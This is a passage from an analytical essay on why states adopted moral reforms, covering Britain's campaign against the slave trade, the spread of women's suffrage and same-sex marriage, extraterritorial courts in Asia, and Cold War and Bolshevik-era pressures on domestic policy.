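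Britain's own consumers made matters worse. Until 1846, high duties on foreign sugar protected the British colonies and cost British buyers at least £5 million a year. When Parliament equalised the duties, demand for slave-grown sugar rose, and by the late 1840s slavers were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Huzzey (2010) argues in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* that the dispute over the duties was between two kinds of anti-slavery thought. One held that slave labour was immoral and also less productive than free labour. If it had been less productive, opening the market would not have helped the slave economies.

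France freed its colonial slaves on its own in 1848. It had agreed with Britain in 1831 to mutual searches of ships, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. French abolitionists had to distance themselves from British organisations and could not admit that France was behind Britain. Kaufmann and Pape attribute emancipation to the republican idealism of the revolution of 1848. British power played a small indirect part, since one of the French abolitionists' last arguments was that Britain might stir up slave revolts in a future war if France did not free its slaves first. Denmark also ended slavery in its West Indian colony in 1848, more than half a century after its decree against the slave trade.

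### Brazil and Cuba

By the middle of the century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. In 1826 Britain had recognised Brazil's independence in return for a promise to outlaw the trade, and Brazil passed a law in 1831. The law had no effect, and the trade boomed as the decade went on.

In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent. It relied on a clause in the 1826 treaty that defined slave trading as piracy, although the government's law officers later doubted that this was legal. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours, and one of them exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 8 July most of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies wanted to resist. Three days later the emperor's Council of State decided to give way, and by 1853 the slave trade to Brazil had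 almost disappeared.

*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that British gunboats alone did not end Brazil's slave trade, because Britain had used force before and failed. In the 1830s Brazil had weak governments and five major provincial revolts in six years, and it could hardly have enforced a ban on its most powerful citizens. By 1850 it had a strong Conservative government, a better police force and a navy. The planters were deep in debt to the slave traders, many of whom were Portuguese and resented as foreigners. The justice minister had authorised police action against local traders before the British campaign intensified in January 1850.

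Several channels influenced Brazil's decision to end its slave trade, as its foreign minister's arguments show. He told the deputies that a conflict with Britain would ruin the country's commerce and public revenue. Brazil's leaders also feared a slave revolt, and a war with Argentina in which Britain might be hostile. These were responses to coercion. But the minister also said that the rest of the civilised world had turned against the trade, and asked, "can we resist the torrent?" Brazil's leaders thought of their country as an outpost of European civilisation, and no other state had come to its defence. Coercion probably determined when Brazil acted, while its leaders' wish for standing among civilised states made it easier to give way and to keep to the decision afterwards.

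The outcome also depended on politics in London. In March 1850 William Hutt, a member of Parliament, proposed that Britain abandon its anti-slave-trade treaties and the patrols off West Africa. The motion failed by 232 votes to 154, and would have passed if 40 members had switched sides. Brazil gave way less than four months later.

Cuba, a Spanish colony, was the last large market for imported slaves. In 1858 the Royal Navy began searching ships in Cuban waters, but it withdrew because Britain feared the United States might seize the island. Slavers could still sail under the American flag until 1862, when the United States, by then in a civil war over slavery, agreed to mutual searches. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British coercion for ending the trade, but their account suggests it could succeed only after the United States stopped obstructing it.

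None of this freed the people already enslaved in these countries. Slavery lasted in the United States until the end of the civil war in 1865, in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

### What the campaign cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996 in development aid that was not tied to purchases from the donor. The campaign also led to war scares with the United States and Spain and helped spoil Britain's alliance with France.

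Their estimate of the economic cost has eight parts:

| What Britain paid or lost, 1808–67 | Average share of national income per year (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
| Business in slaves and in goods for slave traders | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
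| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Extra cost of sugar to British buyers | 0.24 |
| **Total as printed** | **1.78** |

The rows add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the stated total. That difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out to avoid counting some goods twice, since traders exchanged exports for slaves. They do not explain the difference, and the source they cite for the table, one of their own works, is missing from their reference list.

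Ships, courts and diplomats cost Britain only 0.05 per cent of national income. Lost trade makes up about three quarters of the sum of the table's rows, and more than a third of that lost trade was business with slave traders. Much of the cost is therefore income that Britain could have earned by continuing to sell people or supply those who did. Giving up that income was still a real sacrifice for a country that dominated the slave trade. But if the ships and money withdrawn from the slave trade were used profitably elsewhere, the net loss was smaller than the table shows.

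Public debate sometimes confuses the two kinds of cost. The historian Alan Lester quotes a campaigner for a naval memorial who claimed that the West Africa Squadron took half the naval budget and 2 per cent of national output in the 1840s. The economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan compiled new archival data on the patrols for *The Long Campaign*. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the paper found that the patrols used just over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s.

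Kaufmann and Pape also credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. The 80 per cent figure depends on giving Britain all the credit for ending the trade to Brazil and Cuba. Gwee and Tan found that British patrols, which captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, had at best a modest effect on the volume of the trade. The large fall came with Brazil's 1850 law against the trade, which British pressure helped to bring about. Britain was probably necessary for the trade to end when it did, but 80 per cent is best read as an upper limit on what it achieved by itself.

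### Why Britain paid

The best-known economic explanation of abolition comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that the Caribbean plantations were in serious decline and that an industrialising Britain no longer needed them (summarised in Shillington 2019, *The Debate*). Later historians, above all Seymour Drescher, found that the plantations had recovered. In the first decade of the nineteenth century the British Caribbean produced about 60 per cent of the world's sugar and half its coffee, and the decline came after 1807. The historian Howard Temperley, in a review quoted by The Victorian Web, thought that expanding the slave trade would have served Britain's interests best.

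Economic interests still influenced the result. Planters on the older islands expected a ban to raise the value of the slaves they already owned and to hold back newer colonies. Morgan concludes that principle and interest converged, and that abolitionists worked hard to bring this about. Interest explains the timing and terms of each act more persuasively than it explains the decision to keep paying for sixty years.

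Kaufmann and Pape's own explanation is domestic religious reform. Many Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corrupt system as the aristocracy and the established church, which denied them equal rights at home. They believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery, so money was a minor consideration for them. In 1807, with Britain at war, the abolitionist James Stephen told his readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of [God's] wrath".

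These abolitionists were a minority, so they needed allies. Kaufmann and Pape describe a "saintly logroll", in which a ruling faction accepts a moral minority's demand because being associated with that minority makes its rule look more legitimate. In an ordinary political bargain, the minority would return the favour with votes on other questions, but these abolitionists agreed on too little else to do so. After 1832, Dissenters were about 21 per cent of the electorate, more than the gap between the main parties in any election from 1835 to 1857. In 1841, a Whig government fell after it proposed to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms and 33 of its own members deserted it.

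Kaufmann and Pape conclude that British anti-slavery arose within Britain, with little foreign influence. On their account, American Quakers supplied some early literature and signed the first petition in 1783, but cooperation with French abolitionists only did damage. If they are right, the existence of other states explains how abolition spread from Britain, but not why Britain adopted it.

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) gives rivalry with America a larger role in British abolition. Before the American war of independence, few Britons admired slavery, but few had acted against it. During the war, Britons mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans replied that British merchants had brought the slaves. After Britain's defeat, opposing the slave trade offered the nation a way to restore its moral standing. It also improved the reputation of Quakers and Evangelicals,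 which they could use for other purposes. This resembles Gibbon's idea that rulers restrain one another through shame, but here the shame also affected the public.

Brown interprets Britain's loss of America, which many abolitionists saw as a sign of God's anger, differently from Kaufmann and Pape, but the two explanations are compatible. Brown's better explains why a movement appeared in the 1780s, although people had opposed slavery long before then. Kaufmann and Pape's account of the balance of power in Parliament better explains the dates of the laws and Britain's persistence.

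Gwee and Tan studied persistence through the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, and found that ideology was the main factor in members' support. But The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained at the time that the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had turned Hutt's 1850 motion into a vote of confidence in his government, so some members may have voted to keep him in office rather than because they supported the patrols. Even so, 48 members of his own party voted against the patrols.

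Historians also disagree about how easily the abolition of the slave trade might have failed to happen. Brown thinks the British movement might never have arisen. Morgan calls that an exaggeration, because Denmark, the United States, Britain and Haiti all ended the trade within about a decade, which suggests that broader forces contributed. But Galton's problem applies here too, since the Danes acted because they expected Britain to act, so their ban is not independent evidence. The American ban is stronger evidence for Morgan, though it came from a country where slavery was still expanding. Opposition to the trade may well have been likely to emerge somewhere in the Atlantic world, but it was much less certain to win over the strongest naval power while that power's rivals were weak.

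### Was anti-slavery a pretext for empire?

French and American critics said at the time that the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas. Later critics focus on the abolitionists' plans for Africa, which Morgan calls inherently imperialist because they assumed that Europeans had the right to decide the continent's future. Promoters of these plans promised that plantations and trade in Africa would replace the slave trade and make up for the loss of America.

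Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain gained almost nothing from the campaign. The African trade it hoped for did not develop. The naval stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had little use except against slavers. They became somewhat valuable in the 1880s, when European powers divided up the continent, but nobody could have foreseen this in 1807 or even in 1860. A government that wanted naval supremacy or colonies had cheaper ways to get them.

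This is a good answer to the charge that Britain began the campaign for the sake of empire, but it is less convincing about the campaign's later course. In 1851 Britain intervened in Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the town in 1861. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes the annexation to the limits of force, since each intervention failed to solve the problem and led to the next. Even if the motive was sincere, the people of Lagos lost their independence. Kaufmann and Pape themselves describe the abolitionists' programme for freed slaves as cultural imperialism.

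### The last legal abolitions

In the twentieth century, slavery became an obstacle to membership of international society. Ethiopia applied to join the League of Nations in 1923, partly to protect its independence. The League admitted it after it promised to work towards ending slavery, and this condition led to a decree in 1924 that provided for gradual emancipation. Slavery continued, however, and Italy cited it to justify invading in 1935. Emperor Haile Selassie abolished the legal status of slavery only in 1942, after British forces had helped restore him to his throne.

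Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolished slavery in 1962. Yemen did so after a revolution overthrew the monarchy in September. Crown Prince Faisal announced abolition in Saudi Arabia in November, as part of a programme of reforms, a month after he met President Kennedy in Washington. The Saudi monarchy needed American support and faced a new republic on its border, supported by Egyptian troops. We would expect a reform at that moment from coercion, competition for standing or emulation, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered most. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery by law, in 1981, and made slaveholding a crime only in 2007.

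## Why did votes for women spread slowly at first and then quickly?

Britain spent sixty years pressing other countries to end the slave trade. No great power campaigned in this way for women's right to vote, but the reform still reached nearly every country. In 1893, New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections. About twenty countries had done so by 1930, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

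In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink use these figures to support a general theory of how states adopt new norms. They divide a norm's life into three stages and argue that different people act at each stage, for different reasons.

### The life cycle of a norm

A norm emerges when campaigners try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs, and find it very hard to explain their efforts without empathy, altruism or belief in a cause. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found the Red Cross after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured doctors and medical supplies should not be treated as spoils of war. Campaigners also need an organisation to work through, and they may have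 to violate the standards they want to change. Suffragettes, for example, broke the windows of government buildings and went on hunger strike.

If the campaigners win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before a third of all states have accepted it. Some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A ban on landmines, for example, needs the countries that make them. Others are critical because of their moral stature. South Africa had this under Nelson Mandela, and its support for the landmine ban influenced other African governments. By May 1997 about sixty states supported the ban, and 124 accepted the treaty that December, even though the United States refused.

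Once a critical number of states have accepted a norm (the tipping point), many others adopt it quickly in a norm cascade. Governments then adopt the norm even if few people at home are asking for it. International organisations, campaign networks and states that already follow the norm praise those that join and criticise those that don't. Finnemore and Sikkink give three reasons why this works. Governments want legitimacy, because their own citizens judge them partly by comparison with other countries. They also want to conform, to show that they belong. And leaders want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them. All three are forms of emulation, although there is also some coercion when sanctions back up the criticism.

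Finally, states internalise the norm. People stop debating it, and officials and professionals follow it out of training and habit.

### Why a small change can start or stop a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when. A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 suggests an answer. It describes situations such as riots, where some people will act alone and others join only after a certain number have gone first. He called that number a person's threshold.

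Imagine ten states considering votes for women. One will adopt the reform whatever the others do, so its threshold, the number of other states it waits for, is 0. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Now suppose the state with a threshold of 2 is slightly more cautious and waits for three others instead. The table gives the total number of adopters after each round.

| Round | Adopters if that state waits for two | Adopters if it waits for three |
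|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 |

If the state waits for two others to adopt the reform, the reform spreads slowly, then quickly, and reaches every state. If it waits for three, the reform stops at two states. The average threshold is 3.4 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, but anyone who saw only the results would probably think the first set of governments cared far more about women's rights.

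The model also clarifies the idea of a critical state. Suppose the reform would otherwise stop at two states, but the others respect the second adopter enough to count its decision as two. The count then reaches three, and all ten states adopt. The second adopter can be critical without being powerful, because the other governments respect it and the next group was waiting for just one more adoption.

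The tipping point in this example comes at three states out of ten, but it would move if the thresholds were different, so a general rule of one third does not follow from the model. The model is also hard to test, because researchers can usually infer a government's threshold only from when it adopted the reform, which is what they are trying to explain. A harmful law would spread just as fast under the same thresholds.

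### Women's suffrage before and after 1930

*Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. It found that national politics and organisations mattered less as the century went on, while international influences mattered more. *女性参政権成立の計量分析* (Sasaoka, 2023), a Japanese statistical study of the same question, gives the 1997 paper's results for two periods. Up to 1930, Western countries and countries with a national women's organisation were more likely to adopt the reform. After 1930, a country was more likely to adopt it if a larger share of its region had done so, if more countries worldwide had done so, or if it had a member organisation in the international suffrage alliance founded in 1904.

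This fits the life cycle, though splitting the data at 1930 makes a gradual shift look like a sudden one. Finnemore and Sikkink add that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In New Zealand the pressure came from a temperance union led by Kate Sheppard, who argued that women could do nothing about alcohol until they could vote. According to OER Project's *A World Tour of Women's Suffrage*, Parliament rejected her first request and gave way in 1893 to a petition with almost 32,000 signatures.

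Many of the same people ran the suffrage and temperance movements, but temperance never reached a tipping point. Sikkink and another political scientist, Margaret Keck, think suffrage spread further because people in most cultures respond to demands for legal equality and for the protection of vulnerable people from bodily harm. If they are right, a norm's content affects how far it spreads, which would help better norms to spread. But Finnemore and Sikkink also cite Richard Price, who objects that states have banned chemical weapons but never banned other weapons that are no less terrible.

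The great powers followed smaller countries. Australia gave women the vote in 1902 and Finland in 1906. Britain gave it to older and better-off women in 1918 and to the rest in 1928, the United States followed in 1920, and France waited until 1944. A place inside a larger state could start the reform if it controlled its own election law. The list of pioneers in *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) includes several western American states and the Isle of Man, which let women vote for its own legislature from 1881. New Zealand was still a British colony when it gave women the vote in 1893, and Finland belonged to the Russian empire.

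The size of the acceleration depends on the starting year. Finnemore and Sikkink start in 1848, the year of an early American women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, and find that adoption was about ten times as fast after 1930 as before. If we start with New Zealand's reform in 1893, it was between four and five times as fast. The number of early adopters is also uncertain, partly because researchers disagree about whether to count territories and limited voting rights. Teele counts more than thirty countries by 1930, and Pew Research Center finds that at least twenty were ahead of the United States in 1920.

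Adoption also surged around the end of each world war. In Sasaoka's list of dates, which includes some territories and limited voting rights, 27 places had given women a national vote by 1930. Eighteen of them did so between 1917 and 1922, and only two in the following eight years. Another 51 followed by 1950, 36 of them from 1944 onwards. Governments may therefore have been responding to the wars more than to one another. War could have led to reform because governments wanted to reward women's work, or because defeat brought down regimes that had resisted it.

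The statistical studies that Sasaoka reviews disagree about whether war made suffrage more likely, but are more consistent about the influence of other countries. Daniel Hicks found that war made suffrage more likely and that foreign influence mattered too. David Rousseau and two colleagues covered a longer period, from 1893 to 2011. They found that nearly all the measures of foreign influence had a clear effect, while most of the measures of war did not.

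Sasaoka's own analysis of 1900 to 1950 supports the same conclusion. The share of a country's region that had already adopted the reform was the only factor with a statistically clear effect. The estimate implies that a country's odds of adopting in a given year were about five times as high when half of its region had adopted as when none had, but the margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 20 times. The model also has no separate baseline for each year, so some of the apparent regional influence may reflect a worldwide trend.

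### New states and old empires

Decolonisation could produce a similar curve. If countries settle who can vote when they write their first constitution, a wave of independence will bring a wave of suffrage laws, even if no government is paying attention to any other. Teele's figures for 177 countries show how much of the spread had little to do with imitation:

| How women won the vote | Share of countries (%) |
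|---|---|
| Gradually, after some men already had it | 44 |
| By order of a colonial power or conqueror | 28 |
| At the same time as men | 15 |
| By a mixture of these, often on a return to democracy | 14 |

Coercion, or at least foreign rule, therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the cases. Among countries where women won the vote gradually, Teele gives most weight to party competition. Politicians supported the reform when they faced a close contest and expected women to vote for them, and the suffrage movement helped persuade them that women would. In 32 countries for which she has data, leaders of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to be in power when women won the vote. Conservatives in Chile, for example, hoped to benefit from the Catholic Church's influence on women.

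New states do not fully explain the rapid spread, however. Most of sub-Saharan Africa became independent after the period from 1930 to 1950 that Finnemore and Sikkink describe as the cascade. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan took independence into account and found that a country was more likely to adopt suffrage within five years of independence, but that the number of earlier adopters in its region and the world still made a difference after 1930.

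Independence also explains the timing of a new state's decision on women's suffrage better than the decision itself. Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848 but did not give it to women until 1971. Since 1950, according to Teele, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. By then, the founders of new states had different models to choose from.

### Votes for women as a mark of rank

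Some governments gave women the vote without much demand for it at home. Turkey did so in 1934, though it had no large movement pressing for the reform. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to be the most eager to adopt new norms. In *Women and States* (2010), the political scientist Ann Towns makes the related argument that norms create a ranking of states as well as making them more alike, and that giving women the vote became a way for a state to rise in that ranking.

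Towns also found that the ranking had once worked against women's suffrage, because many Europeans in the nineteenth century regarded the exclusion of women from politics as a sign of civilisation and associated women's political power with peoples they considered savage. Consistent with this, Teele's history describes how women had at times voted in New Jersey and in what is now Quebec, but both had changed their rules to exclude women by the middle of the century. The wish for rank can therefore spread either practice, depending on which one people associate with the leading states, and it helped women only after campaigners had changed that association.

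### After the cascade

In 2020 Pew found that none of the 198 countries and territories it studied barred women from voting because of their sex. Finnemore and Sikkink treat women's suffrage as an internalised norm, one that states follow almost automatically. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2020) argues that internalisation is less secure than they suggest. People continue to dispute what an internalised norm requires, states do not always comply with it, and it can decline if it becomes obsolete or another norm replaces it. García Iommi therefore adds regression as a fourth stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms, and uses the ban on torture as her test case.

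Women's suffrage has lasted well by comparison, at least in law, but in practice it has often given women less power than the law implies. Teele notes that the United States, Canada and South Africa let women vote on the same terms as men but kept racial exclusions until the 1960s or later. Some of the countries in Pew's survey hold no national elections. North Korea gave women the vote in 1948 but has never held a competitive election. A ruler who doesn't depend on votes can let women vote while giving up almost nothing, and still gain some standing abroad. This may be one reason the reform spread so widely, and it makes the number of countries that adopted it a poor measure of how much power women gained.

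### Same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage shows how a cascade can spread through one group of states and stall outside it. The Netherlands introduced it in 2001. Seven states had it nationwide by the end of 2009, about twenty more adopted it in the 2010s, and about twelve have since. ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organisations, counts 37 UN member states plus Taiwan, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Sobe para 65 os países da ONU que criminalizam relações homoafetivas* (2026). Other totals are slightly higher, partly because they include Nepal, where the Supreme Court ordered the government in June 2026 to ensure equal marriage rights. St. Palmer (2026), in *Nepal Supreme Court rules in favour of equal marriage*, calls Nepal the fortieth country.

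On any of these counts, about a fifth of the world's states have adopted same-sex marriage, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink consider necessary for a tipping point. Most are in Western Europe and the Americas. Equaldex's *Same-sex marriage*, a crowdsourced database, lists three places in Asia and only South Africa in Africa. South Africa has had same-sex marriage since 2006, and none of its neighbours has followed. GZERO Media (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries ban it, and that support ranges from 92 per cent of people in Sweden to 2 per cent in Nigeria.

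The threshold model can produce this pattern if governments pay attention only to states they regard as their peers. For example, the same ten states could keep the thresholds that led all of them to adopt, but be split into two groups that ignore each other. The five most willing states, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, all adopt. The other five, with thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, do not, because even the most willing of them needs three peers to adopt first.

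Even among close partners, a cascade may remain incomplete after most have adopted the reform. RTP's *Onze países da UE não reconhecem casamento entre pessoas do mesmo sexo* (2026) reports that 11 of the 27 members of the European Union do not recognise same-sex marriage. These are Italy, Cyprus and nine formerly communist countries. The reform is still contested where it is law, as García Iommi would expect. American support for same-sex marriage has fallen from 71 to 65 per cent in four years, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, although the Supreme Court has rejected attempts to overturn its 2015 ruling legalising it nationwide.

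Unlike voting rights, marriage can also cross borders, because couples can marry abroad and ask their own country to recognise the marriage. ILGA World's *Pride Month* reports that the European Union's highest court has ruled that member states must recognise same-sex marriages performed in other member states. In Japan, a family court in Amagasaki has accepted the marriage of a Japanese woman and a French woman who wed in France in 2018. The Straits Times' *Japan court recognises same-sex marriage of couple wed in France* (2026) quotes their lawyer as saying this is the first such ruling under Japan's family register law. Same-sex couples still cannot marry in Japan, and at the start of December 2026 the country's Supreme Court had yet to decide whether that is constitutional.

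## Have governments reformed at home because rivals were watching?

Governments that wanted a higher rank among states sometimes gave women the vote even when there was little demand for it at home. Governments have a stronger reason to reform when a foreign power can use their country's faults against them. Western powers did this in the nineteenth century when they refused to let Asian courts try Western citizens. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each publicized the other's mistreatment of its people.

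### Foreign courts in Japan, Siam and China

Nineteenth-century lawyers in Europe and America held that a state could claim equal treatment only if it met a "standard of civilization", which meant roughly that its laws and courts protected people and property in ways Europeans recognised. Western powers made other states sign treaties that let consuls try their own citizens in the host country, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. China accepted it in 1843, Siam (now Thailand) in 1855 and Japan in 1858. The powers justified it by pointing to torture and cruel punishments in local courts, which gave all three governments a reason to abolish these practices.

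Japan moved fastest. It abolished judicial torture (torture to obtain confessions) in 1879, and its penal code, modelled on the French one, took effect in 1882. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, and foreign jurisdiction ended there in 1899. Siam began to free the children of slaves in 1874, ended judicial torture in 1896, abolished slavery in 1905 and adopted a modern penal code in 1908. Foreign powers gave up most of their privileges there in the 1920s and the rest in the late 1930s. Britain promised China in 1902 to withdraw its courts once it was satisfied with Chinese law. China abolished death by slicing and restricted torture in 1905, and banned slavery in 1910, but Britain and the United States kept their courts there until 1943.

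This was a form of conditionality, but the reward depended on power as well as reform. By 1943 China's main penal reforms were more than thirty years old, and Britain and the United States gave up their courts there because they needed China as an ally against Japan. Siam won some of its concessions by giving up territory, including four Malay states ceded to Britain in 1909. Its king also had his own reasons to end slavery, since freeing slaves took labour from the nobles and gave the crown more people to tax and conscript. Foreign pressure probably did more to bring about the penal codes than to end Siamese slavery.

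Countries bound by the treaties made moral reforms when they ended torture, death by slicing and slavery, whatever their motives. But they also submitted to empire by accepting foreign courts, territorial concessions and laws written to suit foreign merchants. The powers that profited from the treaties also decided when a country had reformed enough to be released from them.

Japan followed the powers' example abroad as well as their demands for reform at home. In 1876 it forced Korea to accept Japanese consular courts. It had given up flogging at home, but in 1904 it introduced flogging as a punishment for its Taiwanese subjects, and later did the same in Korea. The standard required civilised states to treat people decently at home, but the states that set it also ruled colonies, so a government that wanted to join them could copy both their domestic reforms and their colonial rule.

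### The Cold War and American segregation

In the 1940s, laws in the American South still separated black and white people in schools, buses and restaurants. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), the legal historian Mary Dudziak used State Department files to show how much segregation worried American diplomats. Her book *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) extended the argument.

American embassies reported hostile coverage of American racism from all over the world. A newspaper in Fiji described the 1946 lynching of four black people in Georgia. In 1947 a hotel in Mississippi told Haiti's agriculture minister, who had come for a conference, that he would have to sleep and eat apart from the other guests. Haiti's ambassador warned that his government might refuse future invitations to such places. By 1949 the American embassy in Moscow considered race a main theme of Soviet propaganda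 about the United States. Friendly writers were critical too. A columnist at a conservative Greek newspaper wrote that America's Achilles heel was black.

These complaints reached the Supreme Court through the Justice Department. In 1946 Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, wrote that discrimination harmed relations with other countries. The department quoted his letter in a 1948 case about agreements that barred the sale of homes to black buyers. The government's chief advocate said it had never before joined someone else's case solely to defend such constitutional rights. In December 1952 the department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, that quoted nearly two pages of a new letter from Acheson, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown steadily over six years. Congress was blocking President Truman's civil rights bills,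 so the courts offered the best chance of a change that foreigners would notice. When the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in May 1954, the government's Voice of America radio station broadcast the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

This is better evidence of a mechanism than adoption dates are, because officials wrote down their reasons at the time, often in confidential dispatches. Lawyers who already wanted desegregation may still have used the Cold War as a respectable argument, much as Grenville's government had used the war with France against the slave trade. The historian Barton Bernstein argued that staff lawyers produced the briefs and the administration merely went along. Dudziak replies that cabinet members took part, and that the attorney general broke with custom by signing the 1948 brief. She does not claim that the Cold War decided the justices' votes, and their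 opinion in *Brown* does not mention it.

Truman also had strong domestic reasons to act. The lynchings of 1946 led to marches and thousands of letters of protest. In 1947 his adviser Clark Clifford told him that black voters could be important in the next election and might go to the Republicans. The labour leader A. Philip Randolph called for civil disobedience against segregation in the military, and Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate during the 1948 campaign. The school cases reached the courts only because black families and the lawyers of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, brought them.

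The legal scholar Derrick Bell thought that black Americans made progress when their interests converged with those of white people, who in the 1950s wanted to improve the country's image abroad and to head off black radicalism at home. In *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision*, Bell credits the NAACP with bringing the cases but attributes the *Brown* ruling and other post-war civil rights policies to Cold War concerns.

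The political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith made a broader argument in *The Unsteady March* (1999). They found only three periods of substantial progress towards racial equality in American history, which followed the War of Independence, the Civil War and the Second World War. In each period, they argue, the country had fought a large war that required black soldiers and workers, its leaders had justified the struggle against an enemy by appealing to equality, and a domestic movement had pressed them to live up to their words. Three periods are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. Two of the conditions also involve what black Americans did as soldiers, workers and protesters, so a foreign enemy is only part of the explanation in this theory.

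Anti-communism also harmed the movement. The attorney general listed the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing group that took its case to the United Nations, as subversive. The singer Paul Robeson, who had praised the Soviet Union, was blacklisted. When foreign and domestic campaigners asked the governor of Virginia to spare seven black men sentenced to death for rape, he refused, partly to avoid seeming to give in to radicals. Southern politicians called desegregation a communist plot, and Georgia's governor, Herman Talmadge, asked who cared what the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* printed. Revolutionary France had made abolition suspect in Britain in the same way. A rival's criticism gives a government a reason to reform, but it also lets opponents of reform treat reformers as the rival's agents.

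The Cold War explains the federal government's position better than what happened in schools. A court ruling was enough to improve the country's image, and American diplomats also tried to improve it without any reform, for example by sending a black speaker to Nigeria to describe progress at home. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Most school desegregation came after the mass protests of the early 1960s and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold money from segregated schools.

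### Fear of revolution and the eight-hour day

A government can also fear that its own people will follow a rival's example. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) argues that the Bolshevik revolution of 1917 made elites in capitalist countries fear revolution at home, so they made concessions to workers, including more generous welfare policies. Whether a larger welfare state counts as moral progress is more disputed than whether ending segregation does.

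Norway's parliament rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, then passed it unanimously in 1919. In between, the Norwegian Labour Party had come under radical leadership and joined the Comintern, the organisation the Bolsheviks founded in 1919 to spread revolution. The head of the employers' federation called concessions to workers a form of insurance. Parliament also introduced proportional representation, which gave the socialists a fairer share of seats. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the Conservative politician Fredrik Stang as saying the choice was between electoral reform and civil war.

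Rasmussen and Knutsen tested the argument more widely by using invitations to the first Comintern meeting as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear revolution. Among 87 countries, those with an invited party or union had a legal working week 10.8 hours shorter in 1919 than the others. The difference was the same in an analysis of 105 countries up to 1925 that allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year. Invited countries also had about 1.5 to 2.5 more welfare programmes covering industrial workers. Accounting for mobilisation in the First World War hardly changed the result, nor did accounting for membership of the International Labour Organization, which promoted the 48-hour week. Rasmussen and Knutsen also reran the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in earlier years and found no clear effect, which suggests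 that these countries were not already moving towards shorter hours.

These figures measure legal limits, not hours worked, because the study counts every country without a law as having a 72-hour week. Outside Europe, the effect was no longer statistically clear once the study gave each country its own baseline. The larger problem is that the Bolsheviks invited groups they already considered revolutionary, so the invited countries had radical workers who might have frightened their employers without any help from Russia. To address this, the study used support for an earlier radical declaration, from 1915, to predict who would be invited, and the estimated effect grew to between 15 and 21 hours. But workers who were radical in 1915 could have influenced later laws in many other ways. The study is strong evidence that fear of revolution shortened the working week in Europe, but weaker evidence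 of how much of that fear came from abroad.

### Did the two blocs compete on welfare?

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union and its allies claimed to have abolished unemployment and exploitation. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought Western governments had built their welfare states out of fear of this alternative. Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, ran the first statistical test of the idea. Using data from 16 Western European and five communist countries from 1961 to 1989, they tested whether a country's social spending, as a share of national output, grew faster after such spending had grown faster in the opposing bloc. They controlled for income, economic growth, employment and the number of old people.

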